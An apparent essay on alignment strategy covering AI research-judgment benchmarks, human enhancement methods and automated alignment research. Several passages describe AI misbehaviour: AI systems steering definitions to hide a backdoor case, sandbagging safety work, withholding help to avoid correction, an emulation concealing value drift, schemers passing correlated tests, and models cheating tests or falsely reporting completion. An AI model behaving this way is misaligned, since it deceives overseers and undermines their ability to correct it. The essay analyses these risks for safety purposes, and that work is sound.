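Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether AI has good research judgment. Both cover experimental work on AI, so they are only indirect evidence about theoretical work.

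*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as improving the data for training a language model. The models could only design experiments and interpret the results, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments every time. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and computing limit, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard. A model that reached the expert's score in half the computing time counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 came out 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

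*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI system wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

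Even the 60% could be due to chance. If all 19 models had guessed at random on every pair, there would be a 40–50% chance that at least one of them scored at least 60%. But with more time to reason, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when comparing pairs and from 46% to 58% when scoring one proposal at a time, which suggests that its result wasn't only luck. No other model improved in both formats.

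The conflict appears even with the same model. Opus 5 did no better than chance on TASTE, yet it was about 1.1 times as efficient as the experts on four of the TasteVal problems.

A better explanation is that TasteVal provides a score, so a model can try an idea, get a poor score within minutes, and try something else. On TASTE it has to predict which proposal is better without running either. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring rule on the same four problems, and Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop could be chance, but we would expect it if much of the model's performance depended on the score.

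TasteVal also does not test the choice of problem. Its winners succeeded without much originality. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the benchmark may not reward invention. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts measured how much results varied by chance before trusting a small improvement, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

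The two benchmarks also measure success differently. TasteVal uses actual results, while TASTE uses researchers' opinions, which agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered view. The models might therefore have disagreed with the researchers because they knew better, but they also made mistakes that a judge with better taste than the experts wouldn't make. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

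In theoretical work, a proof checker scores proofs quickly and reliably, as TasteVal does for experiments, while judging definitions is more like TASTE. AI will therefore probably produce correct theorems much faster than anyone, human or AI, can tell which ones matter. Developers could train models on researchers' preferences, but the models might then learn to propose definitions that researchers like instead of the right ones.

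### Whether human understanding is enough

One view is that people can safely use AI for all of this as long as they end up understanding the theory, just as they can use calculus without trusting Newton. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is good evidence for this view. Blanc and colleagues can explain what each step is for and why a weaker lemma would fail, and readers can follow the explanation without knowing that AI found the argument. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), which appeared the same month, gives readers another proof of the result.

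The experts did use Anthropic's public models while working on the proof. This would be a worry if they had only the models' explanations, but they could compare each explanation with an argument that Lean had already checked.

Experts may also accept a result before they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed an OpenAI proof was correct partly because it reportedly had a Lean formalization. Yuen had proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016 and knew exactly what the stronger one would mean, but nobody would know a newly invented definition of alignment that well.

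The opposing view is that an AI system that chooses the questions and definitions determines what people come to understand. Suppose ARC asks an AI system for a theory of when networks behave differently in testing and in use. The system considers 40 definitions of "behave differently". All but one cover a model that behaves well until a certain date and badly afterwards. The system presents the one definition that doesn't, along with an elegant theory. ARC's researchers study the theory for a month and understand every line, but it leaves out the case they most needed to know about. Choosing one definition out of 40 gives the system only about five bits of influence.

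An honest AI system could cause a milder form of the problem. It would make fast progress on questions that lead to provable theorems, and researchers would spend their limited time understanding its results. Questions without neat answers would get less attention, even if they mattered more. An AI system may also put less effort into some subjects than others. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts that OpenAI found one of its models did worse on coding tasks when they were framed as safety research, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was strategic.

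Human-led research has this problem too, since senior researchers choose topics for their students and fields follow fashions. But researchers tend to have different blind spots and compete to expose one another's. If most theorists rely on the same few AI models, they will get less of that protection.

Understanding a proof is enough to check it, because any error would be in the proof itself. To check a definition, people also need to compare it with something they didn't get from the same AI. Before seeing a draft, they could write down cases that the definition has to classify correctly. In the factory example, a researcher who had written "an agent that disables its own off switch is not obedient" would have caught the bad definition in a minute. AI can help by looking for other strange agents that meet the definition.

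Definitions from different sources can also support one another. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others defined computability in very different ways, and the definitions proved to be equivalent. Their equivalence did much to persuade mathematicians that the definitions captured the right idea. A proof checker can confirm that two definitions of alignment are equivalent, but their equivalence would be much less persuasive if one AI system had written both.

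The choice of question is harder to protect, because finished research doesn't show which questions nobody asked. People can choose the questions themselves and leave the proofs to AI, which is roughly what happened with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. This would be somewhat slower, since AI could explore far more questions than people can.

If AI took over the definitions, people could catch mistakes more easily in some of the three programmes than in others. ARC can compare a heuristic estimate with the rate it measures by running the network, at least for common behaviors, but a method that works for these could still fail for the rare ones that ARC cares about most. Kosoy's assumptions about learning agents are harder to test, but researchers can look for trained systems that violate them. Many definitions in agent foundations are meant for agents that nobody has built yet, so for now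 people have little to test them against except their own judgment.

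## Checking AI's part in human enhancement

If human judgment is the last check on a definition of alignment, one response is to try to improve that judgment through human enhancement. AI would help with some of the biology, so a reviewer has to ask what would reveal a mistake in the AI's work, and how soon.

### The case for smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that a rare kind of mind can find the right theory from very little evidence. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity long before anyone could compare satellite clocks with clocks on the ground. Most scientists need to be proved wrong repeatedly first. That is usually fine, but a failed attempt at superintelligence may leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who no longer expect a clever-sounding idea to work when it won't.

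Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, worked at MIRI for seven years and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve alignment, according to Mother Jones (2026). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut. He adds that people who build AI recklessly can try again after each failure, until one attempt succeeds and kills everyone. People who want a safe superintelligence may get only one try, so extra thinking should help them more.

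Benson-Tilsen also applies the "reversal test". Hardly anyone believes that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one. More intelligence would therefore probably help. He acknowledges that this isn't a proof. The argument covers only intelligence, and a real intervention might change other things too.

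In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that an AI that does alignment research as well as the best humans probably has to have somewhat human-like values, and giving it those values is part of the problem it is meant to solve. Enhanced humans might have such values by default. Carlsmith supports cautious, ethical work on enhancement and the use of AI to speed it up. Yudkowsky and Soares call for "non-AI paths" but also accept some AI help with the biology.

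"By default" is more convincing for some methods than for others. A child from the best of 10 embryos has a genome that the same parents could have produced by luck. Editing hundreds of genes produces a genome that nobody has ever had. A brain emulation has no genome, and its developers have to accurately reproduce every part of the brain that shapes values.

### What AI does in each method

Enhancement projects use ordinary statistics, which fit a formula to data in a way that anyone with the same data can repeat. They also use narrow models, neural networks trained for one job, such as outlining cells in microscope images. Increasingly, they use general agents such as Claude, which plan their own work, write code and choose which results to report. The delays in the table are rough judgments.

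| Step | What does the work now | What would happen without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a trait from DNA | Ordinary statistics | No delay |
| Finding which variants cause the effect | Statistics, with help from narrow models | Years of extra data collection and cell experiments |
| Designing proteins that edit DNA | Laboratory screening and narrow models | Months or years more for each protein |
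| Turning an edited cell into a healthy embryo | Laboratory biology | Little delay |
| Tracing a brain's wiring | Narrow models, with people correcting them | Impractical except for tiny brains |
| Decoding brain signals | Narrow models, often with a language model | Simple movements would work, fluent speech would not |
| Making an emulation behave like a person | Nobody can do this yet | No known way |

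#### Genes

A polygenic predictor is a statistical model that estimates a trait from many genetic variants. It is usually just a sum:

predicted trait = *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>*m*</sub>*x*<sub>*m*</sub>,

where *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of copies of variant *j* that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and *β*<sub>*j*</sub> is that variant's estimated effect. Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), cites a predictor that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, which means a correlation of about 0.35. Companies already sell this kind of prediction to parents who use IVF.

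The formula doesn't identify which variants matter. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so the formula gives weight to a variant that has no effect if it sits near one that does. This hardly affects embryo selection, because an embryo that inherits one of the two will normally inherit the other. But editing only the variant that has no effect changes nothing. Narrow AI models can help to find the right one. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one letter would affect, for example, the activity of nearby genes. Google DeepMind warned that it hadn't designed or validated the model for making predictions about individual people. Researchers can check AlphaGenome's predictions in cultured cells, but those tests can't measure a variant's effect on IQ.

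Narrow models also help make the editing tools. The editing protein Cas9 can cut DNA only next to certain short sequences, which it must bind first. A team led by Han Xiao at Rice University wanted to improve a small version of Cas9 that worked poorly with four such sequences. They made and tested large numbers of variant proteins and used AI to work out which changes helped. They had promising candidates in about a week, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *إنزيمات «كريسبر» مطوّرة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تفتح الطريق لتعديل جينات مرتبطة بأمراض القلب* (2026). So far they have used the new proteins only in cultured cells, on two genes linked to heart disease.

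Benson-Tilsen thinks that editing or selecting the DNA of future children "is the way that will work". He considers the genetic predictors good enough already. The main bottleneck is giving an edited cell the right epigenetic state (the chemical marks that control which genes are active) so that it can develop into a healthy baby. Solving that requires laboratory work, in which AI has no special role yet.

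#### Brains

Brain emulation needs AI far more. In 1986, John White and colleagues published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, which had taken them more than a decade to trace by hand. In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Neural networks outlined the cells, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting the outlines. In 2025, the MICrONS project released a cubic millimeter of mouse brain with around 200,000 cells, and people had corrected the outlines of only a small fraction of them.

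A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If people corrected their outlines at the rate they did for the fruit fly, the work would take about 20 million person-years. That is probably an underestimate, because human neurons are much larger than a fly's. AI would therefore have to do nearly all the checking as well as the tracing. When Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with two large research institutes, it gave whole-brain wiring maps as an example of data that people can no longer analyze fast enough by hand.

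Brain interfaces rely on AI to interpret signals. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that 256 implanted electrodes let a man with a paralyzing disease communicate with about 97% of the words correct. A neural network turned the signals into speech sounds, and language models turned the sounds into likely sentences. The language models make ordinary sentences more accurate, but they could also replace an unusual idea with a more common one. The man could see the words and reject them, which would be harder if the interface sent its output directly into someone else's brain.

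In 2025, Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues turned the same man's brain signals directly into a voice, without a language model to correct the words. He could then say made-up words, but listeners understood only about 60% of what he said.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting brains to computers would make anyone much better at philosophy, because nobody knows what the computer should compute. He is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue. But current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses a large effect would need over a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

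The method that Benson-Tilsen favors therefore needs AI least, and emulation needs it most. Carlsmith considers emulation the only form of enhanced human labor that could be both fast and easy to scale up.

### Choosing among ten embryos

Suppose a couple has 10 embryos, and a clinic uses a polygenic predictor to choose the one with the highest predicted IQ. The expected gain over a random embryo is

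gain = 1.54 × *r* × 10.6 IQ points.

The highest of 10 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, but it varies less among siblings. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation within a family is 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6. The remaining term, *r*, is the correlation between predicted and actual IQ among siblings.

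If the clinic believes that *r* is 0.3, it will promise 4.9 points. If the true figure is 0.15, the parents will get 2.5.

This mistake is easy to make, because most predictors come from comparing unrelated people. Parents who pass on variants associated with high test scores also tend to have more education and money, so the predictor counts some effects of the home as effects of DNA. Comparing siblings, who grow up in the same home, removes most of this error. Saskia Selzam and colleagues found in 2019 that predictors for cognitive traits worked about 60% better between families than within them. A correlation of 0.3 among unrelated people would then be about 0.19 among siblings, and the gain would be about 3.1 points.

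Published estimates differ by about as much. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by a co-founder of an embryo-editing company, puts the gain from 10 embryos at about 6 points, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.37. A 2019 *Cell* article cited by *Mother Jones* estimated a gain of 2.5 points from five embryos. That implies an *r* of about 0.20, which would mean 3.3 points from 10 embryos. Better data since 2019 may explain part of the difference.

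#### When the error would show

If the clinic chooses the embryo in January 2027, the child will be born that autumn. IQ tests in early childhood predict adult scores poorly, so the first really useful result might come in 2037, when the child is 10. The child couldn't start work as an alignment researcher until about 2050.

Even in 2037, a single child's score would reveal almost nothing, because a gain of a few points is small compared with the ordinary differences between siblings. Researchers would need roughly 160 families, each with one selected and one unselected child, to tell a gain of 4.9 points from one of 2.5. By then the clinic could have sold the service to thousands of people.

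A sibling study could find the error before the clinic treats anyone. Researchers take pairs of adult siblings who have already given DNA and sat an IQ test. For each pair, they compare the predicted difference in IQ with the measured one, and the correlation across pairs is *r*. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.03, so they could hardly mistake 0.15 for 0.3. With 100 pairs it is about 0.1, which is too large to tell the two apart reliably. The siblings' data must not have been used to build the predictor, or *r* will come out too high.

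If the data already exist, the calculation takes days and requires no trust in AI. Even if an AI system wrote the predictor for its own purposes, the study would still measure how well it predicts IQ. But the study can only reveal the effects of variation that already exists among living siblings, so it can't detect harm from the editing process or the effects of gene combinations that nobody has.

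### Larger changes

Embryo selection soon reaches its limits. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, choosing among 500 embryos would gain about 12 points, while making 500 edits to one embryo would gain about 50. Benson-Tilsen also arrives at 50 points, using a different method that assumes strong selection on the DNA and a correlation of about one third. If only half of that correlation reflects the genes' own effects, the gain falls to 25. The same mistake would reduce the gain by two or three points for the couple with 10 embryos, but by 25 for a national enhancement programme, which might not discover it for 20 years.

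#### Outside the data

Benson-Tilsen aims for people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level about one person in a trillion would reach. Only a little over 100 billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been anyone like this to study. The predictor's formula assumes that each genetic variant adds the same amount regardless of a person's other variants, and nobody can check that assumption so far above the mean.

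Animal breeding gives some reason for optimism. Breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining variants that already existed. But breeders could look at each generation before producing the next and discard birds that turned out badly. Modern broiler chickens are also unhealthy. The essay attributes this to the breeders' priorities, but still recommends staying roughly within the natural human range at first.

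A predictor can also fail on people well within the normal range. Most of the data come from people of European ancestry, and in 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues found that predictors for a range of traits were about four and a half times less accurate for people of African ancestry. A clinic that measured *r* in British siblings can't assume the same *r* for a couple from Nigeria.

#### Side effects

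The same genetic variant often affects several traits. *How to Make Superbabies* reports that the genetic correlations between most diseases are between 0 and 5%, and that most of the exceptions are helpful, because reducing the risk of one disease slightly reduces the risk of others. Immune genes are more worrying because some variants that cause autoimmune disease today helped people survive the plague, and a database of living people can't show how much those variants would help in the next one. Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in 2021 that selecting embryos for educational attainment could slightly raise the risk of bipolar disorder.

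These effects grow with the size of the enhancement. Suppose the variants that raise IQ have a correlation of −0.05 with patience, which researchers studying ordinary siblings might well dismiss as noise. Even if choosing the best of 10 embryos raised IQ by 6 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, it would lower patience by only about 0.02 standard deviations, too little for anyone to notice. Raising IQ by seven standard deviations would lower patience by about 0.35 standard deviations.

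#### Changes that nobody can undo

Older gene-editing methods cut both strands of DNA, which can delete long stretches or cause the loss of a whole chromosome, according to UA.News' *Nature publishes review of large-scale genome editing without double-strand breaks*. Newer editors avoid these cuts, but even small risks add up over many edits. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of causing serious damage, 500 edits would have about a 39% chance of causing it at least once.

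Scientists who edit an embryo directly have about a day, which is enough for perhaps five edits, and no one can correct a mistake afterwards. The essay's preferred plan is to edit stem cells instead. Scientists would make a few changes, grow copies, read their DNA, throw away the damaged ones and repeat, turning a cell into an embryo only at the end. This is an improvement because they can catch errors in the DNA sequence by testing cells rather than a child, but they can't catch mistakes about what the sequence does in the same way.

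Adults could at least consent to editing, and wouldn't pass the changes to their children. But Benson-Tilsen thinks editing adult brains could raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at best, because the brain has already developed and many cells would never receive the edits. Nobody could reliably reverse the edits either.

### An enzyme with no known function

General agents can now find things in biological data much faster than biologists can work out what those things do. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude made such a find with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

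According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed that the gene for an odd-looking enzyme sat beside a repeating pattern of DNA. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind most gene editing, was also first noticed as an unexplained pattern of repeats.

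Anyone can confirm part of this by looking up the DNA and seeing the repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, also found that the repeats are highly active when the virus that carries them infects bacteria. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but not its repeats or a partner protein whose function is unknown.

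In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers still didn't know what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive had already said he suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies had fallen. Scientists noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987 but didn't show until 2007 that they help bacteria fight viruses, and turned them into an editing tool in 2012.

Credit for finding the pattern is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding is essentially the same as his unpublished work, which he had shared with Claude in a private account. He doesn't allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right about the overlap, the pattern is more likely to be real, but its discovery is weaker evidence of what agents can find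 alone.

An enhancement project could easily face the same gap. Suppose an AI agent finds a genetic variant associated with slightly higher IQ in five large databases. Statisticians could confirm the association in an afternoon, but learning what the variant does to a developing brain, or to a woman's health in pregnancy, might take 20 years. The project would be under pressure to use the variant before then, particularly if its leaders believed the world was running out of time.

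### Competence and intentions

Carlsmith expects scheming only from systems that understand their situation, make plans and have long-term goals. A neural network that takes in an image and returns outlines of neurons does none of this, and neither do the models that predict what a genetic variant does or which protein will bind to a piece of DNA. Any of them can be wrong in consistent and damaging ways, but researchers can look for these errors without supposing that the model is hiding them.

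General agents also make ordinary mistakes from lack of competence. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several, including Claude and Stanford University's Biomni, to collect genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the best agents weren't consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. The team then made a simple engineering fix, giving the agents a conventional program that retrieves records in a fixed way, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

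Laboratory tests can make an AI agent's intentions unimportant for some tasks. In 2026, Claude designed binders, small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, and two outside firms made and tested them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. One of the firms, Adaptyv, runs an automated laboratory that accepts designs from people and AI agents, and it published the measurements with Anthropic. Whether a protein sticks to its target doesn't depend on what its designer wanted. Most designs in this field fail, and a failure wastes a little money and a few weeks.

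But the test covers only what the laboratory measures, and a binder that sticks to its target might also stick to something else in the body. Carlsmith generally worries less about people's ability to evaluate AI's work in fields like biology than in alignment, but he points out that scientists' usual methods of checking one another have rarely had to withstand deliberate sabotage.

An agent with hidden aims would have the most room to pursue them when choosing among options that score equally on the tests. Suppose 1,000 variants have practically the same predicted effect on IQ, and an agent picks 500 of them to edit. It has about 995 bits of choice, compared with 10 bits for the AI that chose among 1,024 grid controllers. In principle, it could favor variants that make people more trusting of authority.

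This danger is remote for now. Predictors of personality are weak, so the agent would have to know much more than anyone else about what the variants do. The project can also take the choice away from the agent by ranking the variants with a published formula, which requires only ordinary statistics.

Withholding help seems more plausible. An AI that doesn't want people to correct it has a reason to delay the enhancement of people who could. It might report that a promising approach to the epigenetic problem had failed, or never mention the approach. A laboratory can test only the designs it receives. Competing research groups offer some protection if they don't all rely on the same model.

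If a project uses only statistics and narrow models, and people choose the questions, there is almost no reason to worry about AI's intentions. Competence still matters, as do the intentions of the people who run the project. Once general agents clean the data, select the variants and decide which results people see, the agents' intentions matter too.

### Whether human values survive

When Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned", they have in mind people who are only modestly smarter. Such people would only have to be smart enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into superintelligences themselves.

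In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen collects the best arguments he can find against his own position, though he doesn't believe all of them. Society has learned to teach ordinary children values and to notice when ordinary adults are lying or overconfident, but these methods may work less well on people far outside the usual range. Someone who has always been the smartest person in the room may stop listening to advice. Parents who use a controversial technology may be unusually willing to break rules, and may raise their children to be the same. A small group of enhanced people who all know one another could also make the same mistakes.

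Projects will also increase IQ rather than wisdom, because they can measure IQ but not wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

Before enhanced children were asked to work on superintelligence, their parents, teachers and friends would have known them for 20 years, and a toddler can't fake good character to get a job decades later. AI developers have no comparable way to judge an AI's character. But if people became worried about an enhanced child, they couldn't withdraw the enhancement. They could only limit the person's power as an adult, as they would with anyone else.

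#### Emulations that pass their tests

Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons why an emulation could have different values from the original person without anyone noticing. First, scientists understand fairly well what a neuron does within a second, but not the slower processes that shape learning and thought over minutes or days. Second, the deeper parts of the brain have more to do with values than the cortex does, but they are more varied and so harder to model. Researchers in a hurry would therefore probably get the cortex working first.

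Where the biology is unknown, developers of a brain emulation would be tempted to train a neural network to fill the gap and adjust it until the emulation behaved sensibly. This has the same weakness as ordinary AI training, since it selects for sensible behavior in the tests. The emulation might solve mathematical problems, recognize its children and joke as the original person did, but care a little less about other people than that person did.

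The emulation's speed could make the problem worse. If it ran 1,000 times faster than a brain, it would live through 10 years in less than four days. To find out whether it had changed more than the original person would have, the developers would have to wait until that person had also lived through 10 years, then compare the two. An emulation that realized its values had changed might also hide the fact, since it would be as intelligent as a person and would know that its developers could switch it off.

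The developers of such an emulation would think they were relying on a human being, when they were in fact relying on what Carlsmith counts as AI labor, whose aims would be uncertain. Partial success could be dangerous even if nobody ran the result, because methods for copying some of the brain's abilities might help other developers build more powerful AI. For these reasons, Benson-Tilsen considers emulation riskier than the other approaches.

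### Ethical and safety objections

The clearest ethical objection to changing embryos is that the child can't agree to it. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a drawback, but replies that parents could also choose genes for good health and sanity. Another objection comes from history, because governments in the United States forcibly sterilized people with mental disabilities, and Nazi Germany murdered millions in the name of heredity. Defenders answer that parents would now choose without direction from the state. That is an important difference, but a government that wanted geniuses to win a technological race might soon take the choice away from parents.

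Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States prohibit gene editing for reproduction, according to Mother Jones. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. In May 2025, three organizations that represent the cell and gene therapy field called for a 10-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Embryo selection faces fewer restrictions in the United States, where companies advertise it on the New York subway.

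Some geneticists and psychologists think these companies exaggerate. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, says that choosing embryos for intelligence is currently "pretty impossible" because the gain is so small. Even Jonathan Anomaly, who speaks for the embryo-selection company Herasight, calls looking at an embryo's predicted IQ alone "borderline nonsense". A sibling study can settle much of this disagreement, and buyers should ask to see one.

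The main safety objection is that smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen takes this seriously because he assumes everyone could get enhancement, not just people chosen for good character. AI companies could attract enhanced people with high pay and interesting problems. Research on making AI more capable can also absorb more people easily, since they can run experiments in parallel and combine the results, while progress in alignment may depend on a few people who understand the whole problem. A commenter on his essay adds that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the risks of AI.

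A child enhanced to solve alignment could grow up and take a job making AI more powerful. Benson-Tilsen replies that very intelligent researchers should find the danger harder to ignore, and that a world with millions of geniuses working on medicine and energy would have less reason to want superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this objection by requiring governments to shut down frontier AI development first.

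## Weighing these plans against openly AI-assisted alignment research

Without such a shutdown, alignment researchers have to keep pace with companies that use AI to build better AI. Carlsmith argues that if safety work still depends on slow, scarce human researchers at that point, they probably won't have enough time. This is the main argument for AI-assisted alignment, which openly accepts the reliance on AI that the other plans try to limit. If one of those plans turns out to need the same AI labor, with no better checks on it, it has little advantage over AI-assisted alignment.

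### How AI-assisted alignment is supposed to work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes the intermediate goal of building an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). A safe superintelligence would also meet this standard, so meeting it can't be harder than building one, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. Once people have such an AI, they can run many fast copies of it on the rest of the problem. They could also keep reviewing its work and step in only when they find something wrong.

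People can evaluate research by examining the result or whoever produced it, and they usually do some of both. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who is good at catching a colleague's honest mistakes may be relying on the colleague not to hide any.

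Results are easiest to evaluate when success is measured by a number, such as how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. Experimental work is harder to evaluate, but scientists have a good record of settling disputes when they can run another experiment. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, such as defining agency or judging an overall safety argument, where people can only think and argue. Philosophers have long worked this way and still disagree about most of the big questions.

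The plan is therefore to automate experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them with AI help. A method that works in these tests, where the answers are known, may also work on questions nobody has answered. But a scheming AI could help honestly in the experiments and then mislead people about the questions that matter, so the plan needs a separate way to rule out scheming.

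### How it can fail

A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Checking finished work can't reveal ideas the AI never wrote down. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research won't be schemers. If they are, developers could try to detect and prevent the scheming, or they could try to get useful work from schemers anyway, accepting only what people can check very thoroughly. Carlsmith finds the last option frightening and would use it only long enough to learn how to build systems that don't scheme.

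The plan could also fail for more ordinary reasons. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train an AI on. A company might also build a good AI researcher but give it too little computing power, or only a few weeks to work before the next, more dangerous system is ready.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the plan could end in catastrophe even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. In the version it considers, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. Nobody can safely test what a powerful AI would do with a real chance to cause serious harm, so the estimate has to combine many pieces of indirect evidence. The uncertainties in that evidence may be correlated, and people or AI systems may misjudge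 how strongly.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming. They run five tests, each of which a schemer would pass 20% of the time and an honest model would always pass, and the model passes all five. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.004%. If the tests share one weakness, so that a schemer that passes one passes them all, the chance falls only to about 2%, about 600 times as high. Developers who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would be far too confident that the model wasn't scheming, even if each test were sound by itself.

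Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of an error could be the behavior of a misaligned system that developers have already released.

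Even AI researchers as good as the best humans might be unable to solve alignment. In that case, Carlsmith suggests either never building superintelligence or turning to enhanced human labor. But Carlsmith adds in a note that anyone who expects the AI researchers to fail needs "some story about why your enhanced human labor would do better".

Yudkowsky and Soares want people who are more able than any expert alive, so an AI that only matched today's experts would be no substitute. But that is a reason to want greater ability, whether in humans or AI, and AI may reach that level long before people do. Their preference for humans therefore depends mostly on motives. They expect smarter people to keep human values, and they don't think anyone knows how to give those values to an AI.

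### What automated alignment research has achieved

By 2026, AI agents were doing some of this research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak in language models with little human help. A month later, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

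A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to perfection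 that the method had covered:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, so an agent couldn't do well by improving results on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. For two benchmarks, closing 80% of one gap and 45% of the other gives 60%, while closing 80% of one and none of the other gives zero.

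The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, they reduced bad behavior under Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misbehavior over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results.

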